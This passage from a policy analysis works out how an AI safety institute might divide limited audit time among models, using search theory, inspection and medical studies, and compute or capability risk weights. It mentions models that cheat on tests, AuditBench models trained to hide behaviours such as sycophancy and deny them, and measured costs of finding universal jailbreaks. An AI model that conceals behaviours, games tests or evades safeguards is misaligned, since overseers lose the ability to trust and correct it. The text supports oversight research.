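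This cut-off is a general feature of exponential detection. Engler (1970), *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it for two regions and then for any number. Either every region gets some effort, or regions whose probability of containing the target is below a threshold get none. In auditing, a model's stakes take the place of that probability, and C's stakes are below the threshold.

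Open-ended red-teaming may be fairly close to a random search, since testers often try variations on attacks that have already failed. A fixed list of benchmark questions is more like a search in parallel lanes, because nobody needs to ask the same question twice. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but found that it had definite drawbacks elsewhere, and extended Koopman's theory to other curves.

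### What other curves would imply

If returns are linear, A gets every week until there is nothing left to find in it. At 10 percentage points a week, that takes ten weeks, and B gets the remaining two, for a total of 106 units of coverage. At 5 points a week, A gets all 12 weeks.

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a model's audit adds the same amount. The marginal return is then the model's stakes divided by the weeks already spent on it. The best allocation makes this return equal across models, so it assigns weeks in proportion to stakes, which gives 8.6, 2.6 and 0.9 weeks in the example. For the exponential curve, this proportional rule was only a good approximation.

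A pure logarithm gives every model some audit time, because its slope is infinite at zero. That result comes from the formula and probably isn't true of auditing. If the value of an audit grows with ln(1 + w) instead of ln(w), the slope at zero is finite, and the best division is 9.7, 2.2 and 0.07 weeks, which gives C about a third of a working day.

| Return curve | Best division of 12 weeks | Treatment of low-stakes models |
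|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 points a week | 10, 2, 0 | Nothing until higher-stakes models are finished |
| Exponential, 22% of the remainder a week | 8.4, 3.6, 0 | Nothing below a cut-off |
| Logarithmic | 8.6, 2.6, 0.9 | Always a proportional share |

### Audits that cannot be divided

All of these calculations assume that a partial audit has some value, but some audits are worth little until they are complete. For example, an auditor who has checked only half the entrances can't certify that a developer's security would stop a well-funded intruder.

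Suppose an institute has 12 weeks and three such audits to consider. One model has stakes of 100 and needs 10 weeks. The other two have stakes of 70 each and need 6 weeks each. If the institute starts with the highest stakes, it secures 100 units and has 2 weeks left, too few for another audit. Auditing the other two models instead would secure 140.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker has to choose the most valuable set of objects that will fit in a bag. In general the institute has to compare whole combinations of audits, and with a handful of models it can list them all. Ranking the models by stakes per week works here, because the smaller models offer 11.7 units a week and the large one offers 10. But it would fail if the institute had only 10 weeks. The institute would then audit one of the smaller models, securing 70 units and leaving 4 weeks unused, when auditing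 the large model would have secured 100.

Marginal allocation is no help here either, because in an all-or-nothing audit every week but the last has a return of zero.

Many audits probably lie in between, with a set-up period followed by diminishing returns. Suppose that in the original three-model example, the first two weeks on any model go into getting access and connecting the test software, and the exponential curve begins only after that. Spending all 12 weeks on A covers 91.8 units. The best division between A and B covers 89.7, because a second audit takes two more weeks to set up. The institute's sorted audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks cover only 75, because the two weeks on C go entirely to set-up. Long set-up times therefore favour fewer and longer audits. Test software that works on every model would favour more and shorter ones, and might help an institute more than a few extra staff.

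### How returns diminish in practice

#### Rare failures

Simple sampling has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Another 300 lower that limit only to 0.5 per cent, and each further halving requires doubling the total number of trials.

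A model can pass a large test and still fail many times in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. After 3,000 clean trials, a failure rate of one in a thousand is still possible, which would mean a million failures in every billion queries. Aviation has a much stricter standard. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this through failure-free flying alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

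Jones and colleagues get more information from each trial by estimating the probability that a query produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, rather than recording only a pass or fail. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test to estimate how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set. In one comparison they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

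That is impressive, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send, and its misuse experiments cover only attackers who don't adapt. Human red-teamers have an advantage here because they choose their attacks deliberately and can follow up on a near miss. Since the 3/n rule applies to random trials, a good red team should find failures in fewer attempts than the rule implies.

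#### Software bugs

Software security has much better data on returns than AI auditing does. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied programs that bombard other software with random inputs until something breaks. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but each additional bug took exponentially more. If a hundredfold increase in machines turns up five new bugs, five more would take another hundredfold increase. They estimated this by rescaling the timing of real runs and assuming perfect coordination, rather than by running all those machines, so the number needed in practice is probably even higher.

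This is the logarithmic curve, and their model of it shows how it relates to Koopman's exponential one. If bug i turns up on any given input with probability pᵢ, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is very nearly an exponential detection curve. The total would follow the same curve and level off quickly if all bugs were equally easy to find. But some turn up in the first minute and others take weeks, and a mixture of fast and slow curves can look logarithmic over a long stretch. Flaws in AI models surely vary in difficulty too, so a logarithmic curve may be the better guess for a long audit that keeps using the same automated method.

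The rate of discovery falls more slowly when people search by hand. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch, and the rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. If auditor-weeks followed the same pattern, total findings from w weeks would grow as w^0.6, and the best division in the three-model example would be 11.4, 0.6 and 0.04 weeks. This division is far more lopsided than the exponential or logarithmic one, because slowly falling returns give little reason to move weeks from A to the other models.

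Those numbers shouldn't be taken literally, though, because time since launch isn't the same as effort, and part of the decline happened because researchers left for newer programs where bugs were easier to find. Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given program. But programs with twice as many researchers yielded about 2.1 times as many bugs. (Programs with more bugs may also attract more researchers.) If auditors are like these researchers, six people working for one week could find more than one person working for six weeks, even though both count as six auditor-weeks. An institute that has to spend a long time on A might benefit from changing the team halfway through.

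Bug counts can also be a misleading measure of harm. In the bounty programs, later bugs earned higher rewards on average, perhaps because they were more serious. If so, the harm uncovered by further searching declines more slowly than the number of bugs found. But rewards didn't rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding bugs, so a researcher's expected payoff from staying with one program still fell.

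Some evidence suggests that returns may hardly diminish. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. But a constant rate would mean that the software has so many flaws that finding some of them barely reduces the number left for an attacker to use. An audit of such a system might keep producing findings and still have a low detection rate.

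*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco et al., 2020) reports evidence that teams looking for vulnerabilities are more effective when they search broadly before going deep. This is consistent with high returns early in an audit, and starting broadly would also help an institute find out which audits deserve more time.

#### Automated audits of AI models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on AI auditing. The researchers trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times. In each run it could write 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which used a second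 model to produce many varied prompts, this rose to 58 per cent.

Every run had the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer investigation would have found, but repeated runs give some idea. The ordinary agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs, or 27 per cent. If runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one found it would be 46 per cent with two runs, 60 per cent with three and 71 per cent with four. The second run would add almost 20 points and the fourth only about 10. The agent found a hidden behaviour to do with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so a second run there would add only about 6 points.

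Changing the method could help more than repeating it. When the agent could also read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, another automated auditing tool, it identified the deference in 41 of 64 runs, or 64 per cent, which is better than three ordinary runs would manage on the same assumptions. But with the animal-welfare behaviour, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of using Petri, because the agent's budget didn't include the effort of running Petri through 106 scenarios on each model. Still, an auditor who has stopped finding flaws may have reached the limits of the method while flaws remain, and a new tool can make another week of auditing more productive than the last.

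An institute could estimate its own curve by recording when each finding came during an audit. It would have to keep its definitions consistent across audits, since Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that measured failure rates depend heavily on how many attempts testers make and how they judge the answers.

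## Should effort follow the risk or the difference an audit makes?

The calculations above relied on the second of the six conditions, that a week of auditing finds the same share of the remaining harm on every model. This is probably often false of real models. Some have flaws that a tester finds on the first afternoon, and others may have flaws that no existing method would reveal. An extra week of auditing achieves little in either case, however dangerous the model is.

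### When the riskiest model should get the shortest audit

This example uses the same fixed audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks. B and C stay on the exponential curve with a rate of 0.25, so auditors find 22 per cent of the remaining harm each week. Only A's rate changes. At a rate of 2, auditors find 86 per cent of A's remaining harm each week, and at a rate of 0.01 they find 1 per cent. The table shows how much harm each of the six assignments covers, out of 140 units.

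| Weeks on A, B, C | A's flaws surface at once (rate 2) | A is like B and C (rate 0.25) | A's flaws are almost impossible to find (rate 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 122.9 | 100.6 | 28.7 |
| 6, 2, 4 | 118.1 | 95.8 | 23.9 |
| 4, 6, 2 | 127.2 | 90.5 | 31.2 |
| 4, 2, 6 | 119.5 | 82.8 | 23.5 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 127.8 | 69.0 | 31.6 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 124.9 | 66.1 | 28.7 |

Sorted pairing is best when A is like the other two models. In the outer columns, the best assignment gives A the two-week audit and B the six-week one. If A's flaws surface at once, sorted pairing covers 122.9 units and the best assignment covers 127.8. If they are almost impossible to find, the figures are 28.7 and 31.6.

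Extending an audit from two weeks to six adds 11.5 units on B. On A it adds less than 2 units if the flaws surface at once, because the audit finds 98 of the 100 in its first two weeks, and less than 4 if the flaws are almost impossible to find. Value no longer has increasing differences, so the swapping argument fails. When A's flaws surface at once, the institute would even do slightly better on average by drawing lots for the three audits, which would cover 123.4 units.

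If the institute can also choose the audit sizes, it should move even further from the sorted division. If A's flaws are easy to find, the best division is about 2.5 weeks on A, 6.9 on B and 2.5 on C, so A gets no more time than C despite having ten times the stakes. If A's flaws are almost impossible to find, A gets little more than a day.

The best assignment is the same in both situations, but the amount of danger left undetected is very different. If A's flaws surface at once, a short audit finds nearly all of the danger, but if they are almost impossible to find, even spending all 12 weeks on A would find only 11 of its 100 units. The institute would then gain far more from a better way of testing A than from rearranging its audits. Raising A's rate from 0.01 to 0.25 would lift the best total from 31.6 to 100.6 units. If nobody has a better method, the high stakes are a reason to delay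 the release rather than to audit A for longer.

### How much AI models differ

The clearest figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model, meaning a way past its safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. They needed more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend best.

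The effort also varied widely among models released at about the same time. Some developers' models broke quickly, while others took specialists many hours to break. A single model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broke about as fast as the less well-defended closed models.

AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. It compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mainly to how much work the developer put into them. A regulator that uses capability as its risk weight therefore learns very little about how long testers will need to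 get past those safeguards.

Developers still differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks in July 2026, when the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and $24 to find one that worked in cybersecurity alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost over $14,000.

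These times and prices measure the effort needed to find one serious flaw, so they are not detection rates, which cover all of the harm. Seven hours is less than a fifth of an auditor-week, so even a two-week audit would have been long enough to show that the better-defended of AISI's two models could be broken, but perhaps not to find most of the ways of breaking it. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in its two weakest models, and on some models expert attackers could find about ten times as many as its automated toolkit did.

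Weak safeguards also raise a model's stakes. Of two models with equal knowledge of pathogens, the one that is easier to break will probably do more harm if nobody audits it. So the low R² shows that a capability score leaves out something that affects both stakes and productivity, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

FAR.AI suggests that a common standard for safeguards could help governments focus limited testing budgets on the models and domains that need the most scrutiny. The models that break most easily may not need much of an auditor's time. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. A short audit can show that such a model is badly defended, and most of the remaining work is then the developer's. Extra weeks of testing may be more useful on a highly capable model that has survived the first round of attacks, since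 only further testing can show whether a more determined attacker would succeed.

Tests of a model's capabilities, rather than its safeguards, give some support for assigning the largest audits to the highest-stakes models. In 2026 the AI Security Institute and the company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand the cyber capabilities of recent models, so a small test would understate them. If this is generally true of the most capable models, a large audit is especially productive where the stakes are highest, although the extra effort is mostly computing, not staff time. Newer models can also be harder to assess for other reasons, including a tendency to cheat on tests.

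Because kinds of misuse differ, a whole model may be too large a unit for allocating effort. An institute could treat A's biological and cyber safeguards separately, since each has its own stakes and detection curve, and A may deserve a long audit of one and a short audit of the other.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

An audit prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of it. The developer may fix the flaw, delay the release to improve safeguards, or decide not to release the model. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute uses its findings in its day-to-day work with AI companies, and they strengthen safeguards in real systems. FAR.AI mentions a leading developer that postponed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, though it doesn't attribute the delay to an outside audit.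 Companies make these choices themselves. The American executive order, for example, gives officials no power to block a release.

We can account for follow-up by multiplying the harm that an audit covers by the share that someone then prevents. Suppose all three models have a rate of 0.25, but A's developer fixes only a fifth of what auditors find and the other two fix everything. For assigning audits, A then has effective stakes of 20, below B's. Audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks on A, B and C would prevent 38.4 units of harm. Swapping A's and B's audits would raise that to 39.9.

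The swap gains only about 1.4 units. If the institute kept the original assignment and persuaded A's developer to fix half of the findings, it would prevent 61.7 units, a gain of more than 23. An auditor who spends a week helping a slow developer repair a flaw may therefore do more good than one who spends the week looking for another. A developer's record of fixing flaws should also count when an institute decides where to send its auditors. But giving unresponsive developers shorter audits would reward them for ignoring the results, which is a good reason to press them for fixes first.

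#### Models that cannot be recalled

Open-weight models are a special case because their developers can't fix them after release. Once a developer has published the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, people can run their own copies, disable the safeguards and ignore later updates. If an auditor finds a jailbreak the day after publication, the developer can't fix it in the copies people already have.

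An audit of an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication to influence the developer's decision. It should also concentrate on what the model can do without safeguards, because users can remove them. If the capabilities are too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or train the model differently, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leaving out such material worked well on open-weight models of proteins, but that users might undo the effect with further training.

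The stakes of such models can be high. The institute found in July 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A late audit of an open model may still help people other than its developer. If it shows that a dangerous ability is now freely available, governments and companies can strengthen their defences. They will have more time to do so if they already know what the best closed models can do.

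#### Decisions that an audit could change

An audit is also worth little if everyone would make the same decision without it. Suppose a serious flaw in a model would cause 100 units of harm, and delaying the release to remove it would forfeit 20 units of benefit. A perfect audit would reveal whether the flaw is there. How much the audit saves depends on what the developer would do without it.

A cautious developer releases a model only if the expected harm of releasing it is lower than the loss from delaying it. It delays any model with more than a 20 per cent chance of having the flaw. A less cautious developer releases any model unless an audit finds something wrong.

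| Chance of a serious flaw | Average saving, cautious developer | Average saving, developer that releases by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 95% | 1 | 76 |

Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. For the cautious developer, it is greatest when the chance that the model is unsound is 20 per cent, because the choice between release and delay is closest there. At 95 per cent, the developer would delay the model even without an audit, so the audit helps only in the one case in twenty where the model is sound. If the developer releases by default, the saving keeps rising with the risk.

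Whether effort should follow risk depends, then, on what happens to a model that nobody audits. The formula for coverage of harm assumes that the developer will release it. That is reasonable for most models today, since testing is voluntary and companies are competing to launch. If developers or regulators began routinely holding back the most dangerous models, auditors could do more good by concentrating on the doubtful ones.

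### Evidence from inspections and medicine

No experiment has compared ways of dividing audits among AI models. Inspection agencies in other fields have come closer, and their results support sorting more than the examples above might suggest.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that targeted workplaces with high injury rates for inspection from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces that had reported the highest rates, and put the next 7,000 or so on a second list. When a local office didn't have the staff to inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. Johnson and colleagues could therefore compare 6,977 cases in which the software assigned an inspection with 9,164 in which it did not.

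On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 per cent. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have averted if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. According to the results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), choosing workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and choosing those where an inspection would have the largest predicted effect would have averted 2.2 times.

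So ranking by predicted risk achieved about 95 per cent of what ranking by predicted effect did. Most of the improvement came from using a better measure of risk than a single year's injury rate, which was already two years old when OSHA drew up its lists. The researchers also checked the result on the lists for 2007 to 2010, once with predictions that used only data OSHA would have had at the time. Ranking by predicted injuries did slightly better, though by less than the margin of error.

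We would expect this near-tie if inspections reduced injuries by roughly the same percentage everywhere. A 9 per cent drop prevents more injuries where there are more to prevent, just as an auditor-week does the most good on the highest-stakes model if auditors are equally productive on every model. But the near-tie was not guaranteed. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes the most responsive workplaces as those that would work to reduce injuries after an inspection, and points out that these need not be the ones with the worst records.

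Pollution inspections in India offer a second test, in which the regulator had much stronger powers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, which can close a plant or cut off its utilities. The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another inspection in each later quarter. The other 479 plants continued as before.

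The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. They also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. Left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used the trial to model the regulator's behaviour and estimated that its chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

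That is a large benefit from concentrating on suspected offenders, especially since the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. But the threefold figure comes from a simulation that compares the regulator's choices with random ones. It can't show whether ranking plants by expected effect would have done better than ranking them by expected pollution. In the paper's model, the regulator already chooses its targets to achieve the greatest reduction.

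#### High risk and high benefit

In medicine, a study of blood pressure treatment found a much larger gap between risk and effect. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, used two trials with a total of 10,672 participants. The trials randomly assigned each patient a target of below 120 or below 140 for systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. The researchers used the results to predict how much each patient would gain from the stricter target.

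They then compared two rules. The "high-risk" rule gives the stricter treatment to everyone with a reading of at least 130, and the "high-benefit" rule gives it to everyone whose predicted benefit is above zero. The stricter treatment lowered the chance of cardiovascular trouble within three years by 1.65 percentage points among patients selected by the high-risk rule and by 9.36 points among those selected by the high-benefit rule. About a fifth of the patients with high readings did not benefit.

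Part of this gap has no close parallel in auditing. The two rules select different numbers of patients, so comparing them doesn't show how to divide a fixed supply of treatment. The high-benefit rule also leaves out patients whom the treatment would probably harm, while an unnecessary audit mostly wastes time. Still, the people at highest risk can differ from those who would benefit most, even when risk is measured well. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a similar result when the researchers used an overall cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure. The review also describes work on British and Japanese patients in which those at the highest genetic risk were not generally the ones for whom obesity and smoking made the most difference.

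In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) looked for a more general answer in five randomised trials. These covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, class sizes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied widely among people with the same risk.

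The researchers simulated very accurate predictions by letting their model see part of the outcomes in advance. Choosing people by predicted effect then worked much better than choosing them by risk, even when the researchers deliberately biased the predictions or gave extra weight to helping people at high risk. However, they usually could not predict individual effects accurately from the information the trials had actually collected.

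AI auditors have even less evidence for predicting what difference an audit will make. They can't observe the same model both with and without an audit, and they have no records of thousands of similar models randomly chosen for audit. An institute that tried to rank models by predicted effect today would rely mostly on its own testers' judgement, which might be good but has not been measured.

Ranking by how easily auditors find something would be worse than either rule. Conversable Economist reports that the US tax authority gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, so it audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, although it can recover little money from them. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it sent its best testers wherever they could produce the longest list of jailbreaks.

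### When ranking by risk loses little

Sorted pairing can still be the best assignment when auditors' productivity differs by a fairly large amount between models, if the stakes differ enough. In the three-model example, where auditors find 22 per cent of the remaining harm in each of B and C per week, sorted pairing is best as long as they find between about 2.4 and 51 per cent of A's. If A's stakes were 40 instead of 100, the range would shrink to between 8 and 34 per cent. The closer the models are in stakes, the more accurately the institute needs to know how productive its auditors will be on each.

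Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, reach a related conclusion about schools, hospitals and neighbourhoods. They compare a crude rule of helping the places that are worst off on average with paying for predictions about each individual. If places are very unequal, the crude rule does better unless the budget is very large or the predictions are very cheap. They also mention early-warning systems that accurately predicted which students would drop out but led to little improvement. Such predictions are of little use to a school that has no effective way to help the students at risk.

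Ranking models by stakes works well for an AI institute if the harm an audit would prevent rises closely with those stakes. In the OSHA data the two were close enough that ranking by predicted injuries lost only about 5 per cent. The AI evidence is less reassuring. The effort needed to break a model varied 40-fold in AISI's comparison and more than a hundredfold in FAR.AI's, and AISI found almost no link between that effort and the model's capability. Ranking by stakes is probably still a sensible starting point when one model is far more dangerous than the rest. Among models of similar risk, differences in audit productivity and follow-up could easily matter more than their exact ranking.

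An institute can also learn about productivity as it goes. It could spend one week on each of the three models and then divide the other nine by marginal allocation. Suppose the first week revealed every model's rate. The final division would be 3, 7 and 2 weeks if A's flaws surface at once, 1, 8 and 3 if they are almost impossible to find, and 8, 3 and 1 if A is like the others. These divisions cover 128.5, 32.2 and 104.5 units, each within about one unit of the best possible. In 2026, the AI Security Institute released a tool that applies a similar idea within a test. It continues where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

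A real first week would be less informative, especially if the auditors found nothing. Model A might have few flaws, or it might have serious ones that the auditors don't know how to find. Testing the auditors on planted flaws, like those in the AuditBench models, is only a partial check, because an auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may still miss other kinds. The institute may be right to spend its remaining time on B, but it would have no grounds for telling A's developer that A is safe.

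## What if the risk ranking is wrong?

In the examples so far, the institute knew the stakes of A, B and C exactly. A real institute has only risk weights, and the third condition holds only if those weights put the models in the right order. Regulators mostly use training compute, capability tests, how widely people use a model, or the size of its developer. Each can rank a dangerous model near the bottom.

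### Risk weights in use

#### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Its most demanding rules apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI.

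*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can calculate it before release, and outsiders can in principle check it. California's law requires the California Department of Technology to consider similar qualities when it reviews the law's definitions: how early and how easily a developer can tell whether a definition applies, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists.

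A threshold only sorts models into two groups, though. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a little over 30 models in its first two years, so an institute of that size would still have to rank the models above it. It could rank them by compute, but that works only if models with more compute are generally more dangerous.

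Anthropic has given a strong reason to doubt this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Many used considerably less. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the announcement, reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

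Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, California's law covers Anthropic as a developer, but some of the company's models that advance the frontier don't count as frontier models under that law. The EU's lower threshold may still cover them.

The announcement is also a reason to doubt how well outsiders can check compute. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one series of models and now suspects the true figure was about a quarter of that. A regulator with access to a developer's records could do better, but a ranking based on public estimates could have large errors.

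Compute is likely to become a worse guide to risk as methods improve. An article published by the law firm Cravath (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can reproduce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute. It also describes "mixture of experts" designs, which send each input through only part of the model. A regulator could lower the threshold, but that would also bring in more models that are harmless. California's 2025 expert report called fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The report suggested that a small model that helps people write malware should get scrutiny, while a larger one that companies use only for analysing data might not need it.

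Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to set limits on AI development. Loss would reflect some of the algorithmic progress that compute misses. But it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a ranking by loss would miss dangerous skills gained at that stage. Labs also rarely publish their models' pretraining loss.

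#### Capability tests and size

Capability tests come closer to what a regulator wants to know, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it. Their main weakness is that they cover only the abilities someone thought to test. The American cyber benchmark, for instance, doesn't measure abilities involving pathogens. Tests can also understate a model's abilities if the testers don't use the model well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Good tests also take auditor-weeks, so an institute has to use some of its auditors' time to decide how to allocate the rest.

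The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. The EU's AI Act lists it among the grounds for treating a model as a systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a large reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a group trying to make a biological weapon needs only one account, and a dangerous model that a company uses only internally has no public users at all. Revenue, which California uses, measures the size of the company, so it can't be used to distinguish between the company's models.

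California may come to rely less on thresholds. Recommendations published by the Governor of California in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would stop small but dangerous models from escaping the rules, but it would also create far more work for auditors and make a good risk ranking even more necessary.

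### What a ranking error costs

As the swapping proof showed, confusing two models with nearly equal stakes loses very little, but swapping the audits of A and B loses 14 units if each auditor finds ten per cent of the stakes per week.

Missing an outlier loses far more coverage. Suppose C's stakes are really 1,000, although its risk weight puts them at 10. Audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks on A, B and C then cover 60 + 12 + 200 = 272 units. Giving C the longest audit, A the next and B the shortest would cover 646. The error reduces coverage by 374 units, more than five times the total the institute thought it was covering.

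Random errors are usually less serious than this, because an institute is most likely to confuse models whose stakes are close. The table below assumes that each model's score is off by a random factor, independently of the others. A typical error of a factor of two means that about two-thirds of scores are between half and double the true stakes. (The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

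| Typical error in the scores | Chance of ranking B above A | Average coverage from sorting by score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.0 |
| Factor of 2 | 11% | 71.8 |
| Factor of 5 | 30% | 65.8 |
| Factor of 10 | 36% | 63.2 |
| Scores carry no information | 50% | 56.0 |

A crude score is much better than none if its errors are random. An institute whose scores are typically off by a factor of two loses only about 2 units. Even with a typical error of a factor of ten, as large as the gap between A and C, sorting still covers 7 units more than drawing lots.

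### Why sorting by a noisy score can still be best

In fact, the theorem survives noisy scores completely if the institute replaces each model's true stakes with its expected stakes. Write x for everything the institute knows about the models, including their scores, and mᵢ for the average stakes of model i given that information. If the detection rates depend only on the length of the audits, expected coverage is

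E[C | x] = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₙdₙ

This has the same form as before, with m in place of s, so the largest audit should go to the model with the highest expected stakes. Another assignment will often turn out to have been better, but no rule that uses the same information can do better on average.

This is the best defence of sorted pairing. It requires only that higher scores mean higher stakes on average, so the institute doesn't need to know whether 10^26 operations correspond to stakes of 100 or 1,000. A critic who objects that the scores are inaccurate doesn't refute the rule unless they can offer a better ranking.

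However, the ranking by expected stakes can differ from the ranking by raw score when the institute is more certain about some models than others. Suppose it knows that A's stakes are 100, while its middle estimate for B is 30 with a typical error of a factor of five. B's expected stakes are then about 110, because the few cases in which B is extremely dangerous raise the average, so B should get the longer audit. The exact figure depends on the assumed bell curve, but a model with an unfamiliar design may deserve more attention than its score alone would warrant.

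The defence also assumes that the audit sizes are fixed. If the institute chooses the sizes as well, it needs to know roughly how far apart the stakes are, and it may give a low-ranked model no time. The next table shows what happens if C's stakes are 10, as the institute believes, or 100. It uses the earlier curve, on which auditors each week find 22 per cent of what remains.

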